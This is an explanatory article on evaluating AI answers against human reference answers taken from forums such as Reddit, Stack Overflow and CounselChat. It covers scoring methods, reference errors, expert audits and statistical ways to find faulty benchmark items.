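# Evaluating AI answers against flawed human reference answers from online communities

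## How forum answers come to be used as reference answers for AI

Checking an answer from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, usually requires a human answer to compare it with. Paying experts to write thousands of these is slow and expensive, but online communities have already written many for free. Since at least 2019, researchers have built tests of AI from answers on Reddit, Stack Overflow and similar sites. The community answer often becomes the reference answer, meaning the one the test treats as correct when it scores the model's answer. The people who wrote these answers were helping strangers with their problems and had no reason to expect their answers to be used this way. Some of the answers are wrong, out of date or incomplete.

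### One question from forum to score

By July 2018, a Reddit user had asked on r/explainlikeimfive how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. People use this forum, or subreddit, to ask for explanations simple enough for a small child. Another user replied in 327 words that jellyfish do have a rough nervous system and some innate behaviours, that they are very simple creatures, that most have short lives, and that they are over 95% water. Readers voted the replies up or down.

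*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) built a dataset from threads on a forum for people who want things explained. It kept a question only if the question and at least one reply each had at least two more upvotes than downvotes. About 272,000 questions passed this filter, and 25,000 of them went into the test set. The reference for each question is the reply with the highest score, although in 63% of the threads at least one other reply also passed. The filter is a low bar because it ensures only that at least one person other than the author read the thread and approved of it, and many voters presumably did not know the answer either.

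One model of the time copied sentences about nerve nets from web pages, and another generated text that included the lines "They can not move. They move." A program measured how many words each model's answers shared with the stored replies. On one such measure, the copying model averaged 17.5 out of 100 across the dataset, the self-contradicting model 20.5, and the best model 23.1.

Those models are long obsolete, but the dataset is still in use. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) took 1,056 test questions from it and used the Reddit replies as reference responses.

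### The sites and who answers on them

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers and the best-known member of the Stack Exchange network. The asker can mark one reply as the accepted answer, and other users' votes determine the top-voted answer, which may be a different one. Neither is a pure measure of quality. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) showed human evaluators only the text of the questions and answers, to test whether users sometimes pick a "best" answer for reasons unrelated to quality.

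In *StackEval*, Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) built a test of 925 programming questions from Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Each question and its accepted answer needed an upvote. They discarded pairs with images or links and reviewed the rest by hand for clarity, relevance and technical accuracy, so votes alone did not determine which answers became references. All three work for Prosus, the company that owns Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow's blog post *Who watches the watchers?* (2025) recommends the site's answers as evaluation data and mentions that the company licenses them commercially. In *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) object that such tests cover a single exchange outside any real software project. They built their test from discussion threads on GitHub, where programmers share and maintain code.

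Anyone may answer questions on r/explainlikeimfive under a pseudonym. Health forums do more to check who is answering. *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* (Chan, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes r/AskDocs as a forum where people put medical questions to health professionals whom the subreddit's moderators have verified. The moderators are also Reddit users, and votes still decide which replies readers see first.

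CounselChat goes furthest in identifying its writers. Licensed therapists answer under their own names, with public profiles, and only the people asking are anonymous. The dataset drawn from it also records how many people viewed each answer. Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Advancing Conversational Psychotherapy*, used this to correct the vote for exposure, with a preference score of

log(upvotes + 1) / log(views + 1).

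An answer with 5 upvotes from 100 views scores 0.39, and one with 8 upvotes from 2,000 views scores 0.29. The second answer has more upvotes, but a smaller share of its readers upvoted it.

On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, so there is no expertise to check. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) describes the procedure. Commenters include an acronym such as YTA ("You are the Asshole"), NTA ("You are not the Asshole"), ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") or NAH ("No A-holes Here"), and readers upvote the comments they agree with. After eighteen hours, the system adds up the upvotes for each acronym, attaches the winner to the post as the verdict, and never recalculates it. Around half of all comments contain no acronym and so give no judgment. People who comment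 after the verdict tend to give a different judgment, although they keep to the verdict's favourable or unfavourable side.

### Three roles for a community answer

Evaluators use these answers in three ways, and a bad answer does different harm in each.

ELI5 and StackEval treat the community answer as correct. If it is wrong, a model loses marks for answering correctly and gains them for making the same mistake. This second case, a shared error, is hard to spot because the grade looks like any other success. Shared errors are more likely with forum data because, as Stack Overflow acknowledges, many models have trained on public copies of its answers.

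A community answer can instead serve as the comparator, the human answer that an AI answer is judged against. Raters grade both on their merits, without assuming that the community answer is correct. A poor comparator therefore makes the model look better but doesn't cause its right answers to be marked wrong. A reader may conclude that AI outdoes therapists when it has only outdone a quick, unpaid forum post. The result also depends on which post the researchers choose. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *CounselBench* that answers on CounselChat are informal and uneven, so they used the top-voted answer to each question. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) drew on the same site but picked a therapist's answer at random when there were several. The same AI answer could beat the comparator chosen by one method and lose to the one chosen by the other.

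The last role of a forum answer is to represent a community norm that a model should follow. A test of social sycophancy (excessive protection of a user's self-image) can take posts on which r/AmITheAsshole ruled against the author and count how often a model takes the author's side. No authoritative source can settle who was right about a wedding invitation, so a verdict is wrong here if it misrepresents the norm it stands for. It may leave out how close the vote was. If comments voting "not the asshole" collect 5,100 upvotes and comments voting "you're the asshole" collect 4,900, the post gets the same label as one where everybody agreed. A verdict may also reflect the subreddit accurately but differ from what people elsewhere think. In either case, the test penalizes a model for a defensible opinion or rewards it for siding with one particular group.

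### How graders produce a score

The oldest of the common methods counts shared words. ROUGE is a family of such scores. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the model's answer m words and the reference n words, the usual form of the score is

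2L / (m + n),

which runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Suppose the reference is "Jellyfish have a simple nerve net". A model that writes "Jellyfish have no nerve net" shares four words in order and scores 8/11, or 0.73, for a false statement. A model that writes "A loose ring of neurons coordinates them" shares only the word "a" and scores 2/13, or 0.15, for a true one. The effect is less stark with real answers, which are longer, but the score still does not measure meaning. ROUGE was nonetheless the standard measure on ELI5 for years. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) reprints the dataset's public description, which defines performance as the ROUGE score against the reference and gives 0.149 as an example result. Xu, Song and colleagues later found in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*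 (2023) that neither ROUGE nor any other automatic metric they tried reliably matched human judgments of overall quality.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, can recognise a paraphrase of the reference answer. In StackEval the judge sees the question, the accepted answer and the model's answer, reasons step by step, and gives a grade from 0 to 3. A model's result is its acceptance rate, the share of its answers graded 2 or 3. Shah and his co-authors tested six judges on 136 questions that human experts had also graded. Showing the judge the reference raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the experts from 78.3% to 83.6%, while the other five gained between 0.8 and 1.6 points. However, the experts had also graded by comparing each answer with the accepted answer, so an error in it could mislead both expert and judge, and their matching wrong grades would count as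 agreement.

The judge's instructions also affect the grade. In *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), a test of understanding large bodies of code, a model's answer earns full marks for completeness if it covers every key point in the reference. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) has a judge award 0 to 5 points for coverage of the reference's main teaching points. Experts wrote the references in that study, and the judge's score was within one point of an expert's about 92% of the time. If the reference were a forum reply instead, a model graded under the same instructions would get no credit for a point that the reply's author forgot, and would lose marks for leaving out a point that the author got wrong.

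Blind side-by-side rating needs no reference answer. Raters score a human and an AI answer to the same question without knowing which is which. Li and colleagues recruited 100 mental health professionals and gave each of them five questions. Each question came with one answer from a therapist and three from different models, in random order, and the raters did not know that any of the answers came from an AI. Five raters independently scored each answer on overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency, toxicity and whether it gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, which produced 2,000 ratings. This is the usual method when the community answer is a comparator, but it takes far longer than scoring answers with a program. The median rater spent 1 hour 22 minutes.

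Cost probably explains some of the recent change in how LLM answers are scored. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests of LLMs. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share using human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%, while the share using LLM judges rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. Scoring by reference or metric fell from 72.6% to 59.6%, but the use of references may have fallen less than that, because a judge can also be given a reference. All these figures are approximate because an LLM sorted the papers, and Wang checked which papers belonged in the collection but not whether the scoring labels were right.

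### Ways a reference answer can be wrong

A reference error is a fault in the reference answer itself, and it may take several forms.

- The answer may be false. Among the replies that Fan and colleagues printed as a random sample of their data, one defines an antisymmetric relation in mathematics as a relation where "Rxy never equals Ryx for distinct x and y". The standard definition rules out only that both are true. Both may be false, as with "divides": 2 does not divide 3, and 3 does not divide 2. A model that gives the textbook definition contradicts this reference.
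- It may be outdated. A programmer who wrote in 2018 that Python had no built-in way to raise several unrelated errors together was right until version 3.11 added one in 2022. StackEval's questions run from January 2018 to September 2023.
- It may be unsafe. A forum member who tells a stranger to stop an antidepressant overnight may have correctly identified the drug as the cause of the complaint, and the advice can still do harm, because sudden withdrawal has effects of its own.
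- It may be incomplete. To a question about why people go bald on top and keep the hair at the sides, one Reddit user offered a single theory, about tension in the tissue over the skull. An expert working for Xu and colleagues preferred a model's answer that covered both hormonal and environmental causes, and remarked that both answers had missed genetics. Some replies hardly answer at all. One in ELI5, on whether a person can sue a rescuer who broke their rib, ends with "Sorry, this response has become useless".

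A fifth problem arises when a grader treats the reference as the only right answer. For example, a programmer can reverse a string in JavaScript with built-in functions or with a loop. If the accepted answer uses a loop, such a grader will mark a correct answer that uses built-in functions as wrong.

### Four views on what to do

Evaluators who agree that some community answers are wrong disagree about what to do about them. Some would keep those answers as the standard, since the votes and the asker's choice show what satisfied people with a real problem. Others want qualified people to check the references before anyone scores a model against them. A third group would estimate how often the references are wrong and correct the scores to match. A fourth would grade without a reference answer, such as by running the code or scoring against a rubric, a list of criteria a good answer should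 meet.

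## The case for judging AI by community answers

Five arguments support keeping community answers as the standard. They are largely independent, and only two, the ones about votes and rankings, depend on the answers being mostly correct.

### What people would otherwise have read

Without a chatbot, a student who wants to stop putting off coursework would probably not consult a psychologist, but might search the web and read a Reddit thread. If so, that thread is the right comparison for the chatbot's answer, even if the thread's advice is poor, because the aim is to find out whether the chatbot leaves people better or worse off.

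Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, made the general case in *The Best Available Human Standard* (2023), when GPT-4 was the leading model. He asks whether the best available AI would do better than "the best available human that is actually able to help". In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Jason Collins observes that tests compare AI with actual people, but people who debate replacing humans with AI often imagine "an idealised human", such as a skilled physician with an excellent bedside manner.

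Researchers who compare AI with forums reason similarly. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call online crowd advice the "long-standing status quo" and compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 with comments from r/getdisciplined, a self-discipline subreddit with over two million subscribers. Li and colleagues note that sites like CounselChat are often a primary source of support, especially for people who cannot get full-length therapy or do not feel ready for it.

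None of this requires the forum to be right. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the forum gets 60 right and the model 70. Both are right on 45, only the model on 25, only the forum on 15, and neither on the last 15. If the forum is a comparator, the model gives ten more right answers than the forum. If the forum's answers are the reference, the model scores 60%, because the two agree on the 45 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong. A program that copied the forum would score 100% without giving anyone a better answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) follows this distinction by comparing models with human replies to open-ended questions without treating those replies as the ground truth.

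The argument fails if the person would not have read the forum post. Mollick concedes that for many people the best available human "is nobody", so the chatbot only has to be better than no advice. Other people would have phoned a doctor. Even for regular forum users, the posts in these studies may not be typical. Kumar and colleagues started from the 1,000 top posts asking for advice and dropped those without enough usable comments, so every question in their study had attracted more attention than many posts do. Now that millions of people ask chatbots for advice, the alternative to a new model may be an older one. A trial could settle much of this by withholding the chatbot from some participants and recording where they go for advice instead and how they fare.

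### Questions that people really asked

*MoNaCo* (2025), a test built from complex questions, points out that people who ask for information usually don't know the answers, unlike people who write exam questions. Li and colleagues argue that exam-style medical tests don't show how models handle the open-ended questions patients actually ask, which mix symptoms with worries about treatment and a need for comfort.

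Having a program write the questions does not solve the problem. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared questions a program generated from a set of documents with questions students supplied in a survey. The program wrote full, formal sentences, such as one asking which administrative requirements apply to next semester's registration, while students wrote "Timetable?" The generated questions were also all answerable, since each was written from a document that contained the answer. A test made of them cannot show what a system does when its documents contain no answer.

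However, that study partly undercuts the claim that real questions are more varied. The program's questions ranged over all the documents, while the students' clustered around urgent matters such as exam deadlines. Real questions better represent what people need, but an evaluator who also wants variety may have to select for it. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, used quotas. Each topic has 50 questions taken from real posts, with at least ten in each of three length bands and at least ten that mention something the person had already tried. It also excludes posts that had screenshots or needed a follow-up question, so its selection is tidier than what people really send.

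Forum material is easy to collect in large amounts. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gathered 22,451 posts and 684,360 direct replies from six months of r/AmITheAsshole for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*.

But these arguments only support using community questions, and an evaluator can take questions from Reddit and have experts answer them. Whether this is worth the extra cost depends on how much expert answers would change model scores and rankings, which an evaluator could test on a sample of a few hundred questions.

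Models may also have already seen the questions. Russo and colleagues had a model reword each post and then asked the model three times whether the result came from r/AmITheAsshole. Only 7.2% of posts went unrecognised all three times, which cut the dataset to 1,618. The model could not have memorised the posts, because they dated from after its training data ended, so it was presumably recognising the type of story. A better check for memorisation would compare a model's results on posts from before and after the end of its training data.

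### Votes, comments and edits

Stack Overflow's users vote on each other's answers, comment on them and edit them. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) describes an answer's score, its upvotes minus its downvotes, as the community's assessment of its usefulness and quality. *RAG-Reflect* (2026) describes voting as a way to separate good answers from poor ones, and gives an example of a comment on an accepted answer that led the asker to update it. The argument is that an answer that has survived years of this scrutiny is probably sound. Cole and colleagues' favourable findings on health forums lend this argument some support.

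Dataset builders justify their choices by treating votes as a sign of quality. *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) used only questions with at least 50 upvotes and at least one positively rated answer, "to ensure high-quality data". Li and colleagues justify using top-voted answers by calling upvotes a "publicly observable indicator of perceived helpfulness and relevance". Kumar and colleagues call votes "a usable signal of perceived quality". Both teams write "perceived", which is a weaker claim than saying that votes remove wrong answers. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what Reddit users reward, treats a high score as approval "rather than a guarantee of accuracy or quality".

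The professionals in Li and colleagues' study rated the top-voted therapist answers 2.60 out of 5 on average for overall quality, and the three models' answers between 3.26 and 4.29. An answer can therefore win the vote and still strike professionals as mediocre. But the professionals did not see the lower-voted answers, and voters may well have picked the best of a weak set.

The evidence on code is similarly mixed. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) cites one study in which even highly upvoted Stack Overflow answers often misused APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another, and a second in which Python snippets with fewer code violations tended to get more votes. Votes therefore seem to carry some information about quality, but answers also get votes just for being posted earlier, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components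 of Preference* (2026) notes.

Comments and edits help only if the benchmark includes them. StackEval's judge doesn't receive comments, so it would miss a user's warning under an accepted answer that the code stopped working two versions ago. It also doesn't receive edits made after the benchmark's builders copied the answer.

Experts could directly test how well votes filter for quality by rating high-voted and low-voted answers to the same question without seeing the votes. Evaluators need to know how often the higher-voted answer is better and how often it is good enough to serve as a reference.

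### Errors that leave the ranking alone

Many evaluators only want to know which of two models is better. Wrong reference answers may do little harm to that comparison if they lower both models' scores by a similar amount.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) studied tests of search systems in which human assessors decide which documents are relevant to a query. The assessors disagreed substantially, but replacing one set of judgments with another hardly changed the ranking of the systems.

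Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, give the mathematics for questions with two possible answers. Suppose each reference is correct with probability q, which is greater than one half, and that its errors have nothing to do with the models' errors. A model with true accuracy a agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

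If the better model's true accuracy is higher by ε, the expected gap between the two scores is

(2q − 1)ε.

This is smaller than ε but still positive. With references that are 80% correct, models with true accuracies of 70% and 80% score 62% and 68%. The better model still leads, by 6 points where the true lead is 10. (The errors lower a score only if the model is right more than half the time. They raise the score of a model that does worse than chance.)

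Because a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, the evaluator here would need roughly 2.8 times as many questions for the same confidence. That is not much of an obstacle when a forum has thousands of them. Dorner and Hardt also prove that, with a large enough budget, an evaluator trying to find the better of two models should collect one label for each of many questions rather than several labels for each of fewer questions.

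Full independence is more than the argument needs. Only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right affect the gap. Let B be the share of questions that only the better model gets right, and W the share that only the worse model gets right. Let u be the accuracy of the references on the first group and v their accuracy on the second, both above one half. The expected gap is then

(2u − 1)B − (2v − 1)W.

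Since B is larger than W, the better model comes out ahead in expectation whenever u is at least as large as v. So the argument assumes that the references are at least as accurate on questions that only the better model gets right as on questions that only the worse model gets right.

Forum answers could break it. Suppose B is 20% and W is 10%, so the better model truly leads by 10 points. If the references are 60% correct on the first group and 95% correct on the second, the worse model scores 5 points higher. This could happen when a forum keeps repeating outdated advice that the worse model has learned, while the better model gives current answers. Dorner and Hardt consider such cases unusual and give the example of a worse model that trained on part of the test set, which is a realistic worry when the references come from public websites.

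Indirect evidence suggests that mistakes spread through shared training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and listed overlapping internet training data as the first possible cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

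None of these studies compared the models' mistakes with a forum's. Besides, a mistake both models share gives neither an advantage. The forum's mistakes can distort the ranking only if one model has learned more of them than the other.

Something like this may already have happened with search systems. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) collected new judgments for a popular 2019 test in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. The overall ranking held, with about 95% of pairs of systems keeping their order (a correlation of 0.897). But some recent systems dropped sharply, possibly because years of development against the same test had fitted them to the original assessors' opinions.

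An evaluator can check the assumption for any two models with fairly little expert review. Experts only need to review references for questions where exactly one of the models matches the reference, and can then use the results to estimate u and v.

### Questions with no correct answer

Some questions have no right answer, so a community can't get them wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that scoring AI against one fixed label is "fundamentally misguided" on matters such as moral permissibility or humour. They want labels to come from real people's responses.

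To support this, researchers gave 117 people 30 items from each of nine established tests. On average, people's responses matched the official label 69.7% of the time. On a test of recognising supportive language, agreement was 45%, which is worse than guessing. That test labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

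A forum where people judge each other's behaviour has many such responses. The dataset behind *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) contains over 7 million individual verdicts from r/AmITheAsshole. However, Ying and colleagues' argument does not justify using the forum's final verdict as the label, because they also object to majority votes, which discard the range of opinion.

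Russo and colleagues kept that range. Their 1,618 dilemmas come with 51,776 human judgments. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. If 55% of commenters accept what someone did and a model accepts it in 90% of its runs, the difference is 0.35. The average difference for the GPT models was 0.25, and it rose to about 0.34 where commenters were almost evenly split. On those dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". A test with a single label per post would have scored those verdicts as right or wrong without showing that the models were far more one-sided than the commenters.

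This argument doesn't apply to Stack Overflow, because Ying and colleagues exempt tasks that have a standard of correctness, such as writing programs. They also want to know whether AI resembles people, but someone asking for advice may hope for better judgment than the average stranger's. And personal questions often contain factual ones. For example, whether a tenant was wrong to withhold rent depends partly on the law, which commenters can misunderstand.

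Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole chose to be there, so even on purely moral questions they may not think like other people. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* cites earlier work in which male and older posters received harsher verdicts. That could be prejudice, or those posters may have described worse behaviour. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) tried to isolate the effect of the poster's declared gender and reports no bias. Researchers could check how closely the forum's views match the public's by showing the same posts to a representative sample and comparing the two spreads of opinion. If they differ widely, a model's score should be described as agreement with the subreddit's commenters.

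## The case for having experts check the reference answers

Questions about code or medicine, unlike disputes over wedding invitations, usually have better and worse answers, and a qualified person can often tell which is which. Many evaluators therefore want experts to check the references before anyone trusts a score. This matters more as models improve. If 5% of the references are wrong, they explain few of the apparent failures of a model that gets half the questions right, but probably most of those of a model that gets 97% right.

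The best-documented checks looked at references from exams, annotators and specialists, not forums. They found plenty of errors even there.

### How a check works

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, recorded each step of an expert audit. Their test asks which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. In a sentence about "two of the 10 auctioned fields", the existing label for "fields" was enclosed farmland, although these were oil fields.

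1. They chose which items to check. A random sample shows how common errors are in the whole test, while a targeted one finds more errors per hour of work. They targeted, by having eight versions of GPT-5.5 answer all 4,917 items and picking the 363 where at least six versions disputed the label.
2. They hid the source. Three professional lexicographers saw the sentence and the possible senses, but not which sense was the existing label or which one a model preferred. (The screen did highlight senses that earlier annotators or models had found plausible, which may have nudged them.)
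3. The lexicographers worked independently, without seeing each other's choices, and could answer that no sense fitted.
4. A rule fixed in advance settled disagreements. A sense became the label if at least two of the three chose it.
5. They corrected or deleted the faulty items. The audit changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items, either because two lexicographers could not answer or because no two agreed.

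In a similar check of Stack Overflow answers, programmers would read the question and the answer without seeing the votes or the accepted mark.

Correcting a flawed test item can introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a trial in which language models, not experts, rewrote flawed questions from a test called TruthfulQA. The share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions. Deleting items is safer, but it can change the test's mix of topics and difficulty, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable.

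### What physicists found in six benchmarks

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked why models that physicists find useful in their work score badly on physics tests. On four benchmarks, they collected the questions where the benchmark's own grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. There were 250 of these among 502 questions. Physics PhD students then sorted the failures into three groups:

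- model errors, where the question and reference are sound and the model is wrong
- grader errors, where the model's answer is right but the grader fails to recognise it
- benchmark errors, where the question or its reference answer is faulty.

Only 12 of the 250 failures (4.8%) were model errors. Another 95 (38%) were grader errors, and 143 (57.2%) were benchmark errors.

In one grader error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and got no credit because the grader didn't recognize that this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. In one benchmark error, the reference answer for a ratio that cannot be negative was −√2 instead of 2 − √2, because someone made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. Another question asked for an electron's flight time without giving any distance or speed.

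On the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question they took on, whether or not the model had failed it. Under the protocol, they were to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, which makes them less likely to accept a plausible wrong answer. They repaired faulty questions where they could.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
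|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

Each score is an average over four attempts per question, or five for the first CritPt score.

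Better references explain only part of these increases. On PRISM-Physics, most of the failures came from a grader that could not recognise equivalent formulas. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 questions under review before anyone had repaired them, when the team graded its answers against solutions written by the team's own physicists. CMT-Benchmark is the clearest case, because the team used the same grader before and after and kept 49 of the 50 questions, and the score still rose by 26 points.

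Although specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam, at least 86 of the 202 text-only questions in its physics part, HLE-Physics, were faulty. Even when experts write the reference answers, other experts evidently still need to check them.

### Using models' results to find suspect items

A teacher who sees the best students fail a question that weaker students pass will suspect the answer key. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, makes this precise. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 114 models. In their version, the probability that a model matches the reference on a question is

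c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number a sets how steeply the curve rises. A very weak model matches the reference with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

The formula was fitted to each question twice, first with d fixed at 1 and then at 0. With d = 1, it predicts that stronger models match the reference more often. With d = 0, it becomes c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which predicts that stronger models match the reference less often. If the second version fits the results better, the question is suspect.

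This flagged 874 of 19,164 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was acceptable), compared with 3% of the others. One flagged question came from GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. In it, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat in 30 days. The reference answer is 150, but the right answer is 240, which was not among the options.

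However, the 81% and the 3% both depend on GPT-5.4's judgments. Land and Bikel reviewed only the most suspicious questions by hand. GPT-5.4 may well make the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement flagged the questions, which would make the method look better than it is.

The unflagged questions far outnumber the flagged ones, so 3% of them is still about 550 bad items, compared with about 710 among the flagged. Experts who reviewed only the flagged questions would miss roughly four in ten of the bad items.

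The method also raises false alarms. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that Land and Bikel assumed to be correct because other experts had validated it. Weak models seem to guess at these questions, while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong option. This looks the same in the results as a wrong reference answer, so someone still has to check each flagged question.

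Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, combined a statistical filter with human review. The filter flags a question when models that answer it correctly tend to get other questions wrong. Reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests, then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine sets. In the worst set, 84% of those 50 questions were faulty.

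Forum references pose a particular problem for these methods because strong models may have learned a forum's mistakes. If so, they will match the wrong reference and the question will look sound. The methods also need results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations.

### Earlier corrections

This kind of checking predates chatbots. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag likely errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. On average, they confirmed 51% of the suspected errors, which put the error rate across the ten datasets at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for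 a collection of quick drawings.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models in the two image datasets studied closely. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and gave the right labels less often. If the share of such images in ImageNet had been modestly higher, a small model would have outscored a larger one on the corrected labels.

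Researchers later corrected tests of language models. MMLU-Redux, by Gema and colleagues, is a re-annotated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. According to Land and Bikel, Gema and colleagues found enough errors to change the ranking of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used a 2025 re-annotation that marked 374 of 5,984 MMLU questions (6.25%) as faulty.

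The "platinum" benchmarks from Vendrow and colleagues are cleaned versions of tests that leading models had nearly mastered. Their annotations mark 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the revision and second afterwards. This fits Northcutt and colleagues' finding if the models' scores were very close, because a few bad questions can then decide the order.

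The gains can also be large on harder tests. Eight models' accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on average on *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had been faulty.

One round of checking is rarely enough. A reviewer working with Truong and colleagues found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the platinum revision had missed. Philippov and colleagues changed 211 labels that had already been through another team's correction in 2022.

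### When the experts disagree

If experts disagree, a reference that one of them has approved may be only one person's opinion. In the physics audit, two reviewers classified 196 of the failures and disagreed on 56 (29%). The three lexicographers all chose the same sense for only 35.5% of their items. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.537, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Medical specialists, including dermatologists, also disagree.

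These figures overstate the problem somewhat. In 34 of the 56 physics disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. Only 22 cases, or 11%, involved disagreement about whether the model was at fault. The lexicographers judged items that had already proved contentious for models, and the dictionary draws very fine distinctions. When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that mean practically the same thing, full agreement rose to 63.1%. Experts judging forum answers might likewise disagree about whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 3 and still agree that it is safe.

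The usual remedy is to use several experts. If each of three experts is right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller if they all learned the same mistake in training. If the experts remain split, that is a good reason not to use a single reference answer. The evaluator can instead drop the question or publish all their answers, as Philippov and colleagues did.

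### What checking costs

Expert time is the main obstacle. Ansari and colleagues needed 446 reviews to sort 250 failures, and they had no suitable specialists for 14 of CritPt's 70 questions. A small team of programmers could check the 925 questions in StackEval, but checking all 25,000 test questions in ELI5 is hardly realistic because they cover every subject Reddit users ask about.

A model can do a first pass. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it called invalid were invalid. Most of these were grading problems, though, which are easier to spot than a subtle mistake in a medical answer. A first pass may also influence later reviewers. The PhD students in the physics audit saw an AI-written review of each failure alongside the question, and some may have deferred to it.

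An evaluator who only wants to know how many references are wrong needs far fewer checks. If experts examine 200 references at random and find 40 wrong, the error rate for the whole test is probably between 14% and 26%, however many thousands of references it contains. Errors in the unchecked references remain, but the evaluator can also use the sample to correct the scores statistically.

### Checking only the failures

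Auditors often check only the questions that models fail, to save money. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed the answer key only where at most one model agreed with it, and found two wrong answers in a high-school exam. But checking only the failures can only raise a model's score.

Suppose a model matches the reference on 70 of 100 questions. Experts check the 30 mismatches and find that the model was right in 16 of them, so its score rises to 86. If they had also checked the 70 matches, they might have found four where the model and the reference were both wrong, which would make the true score 82.

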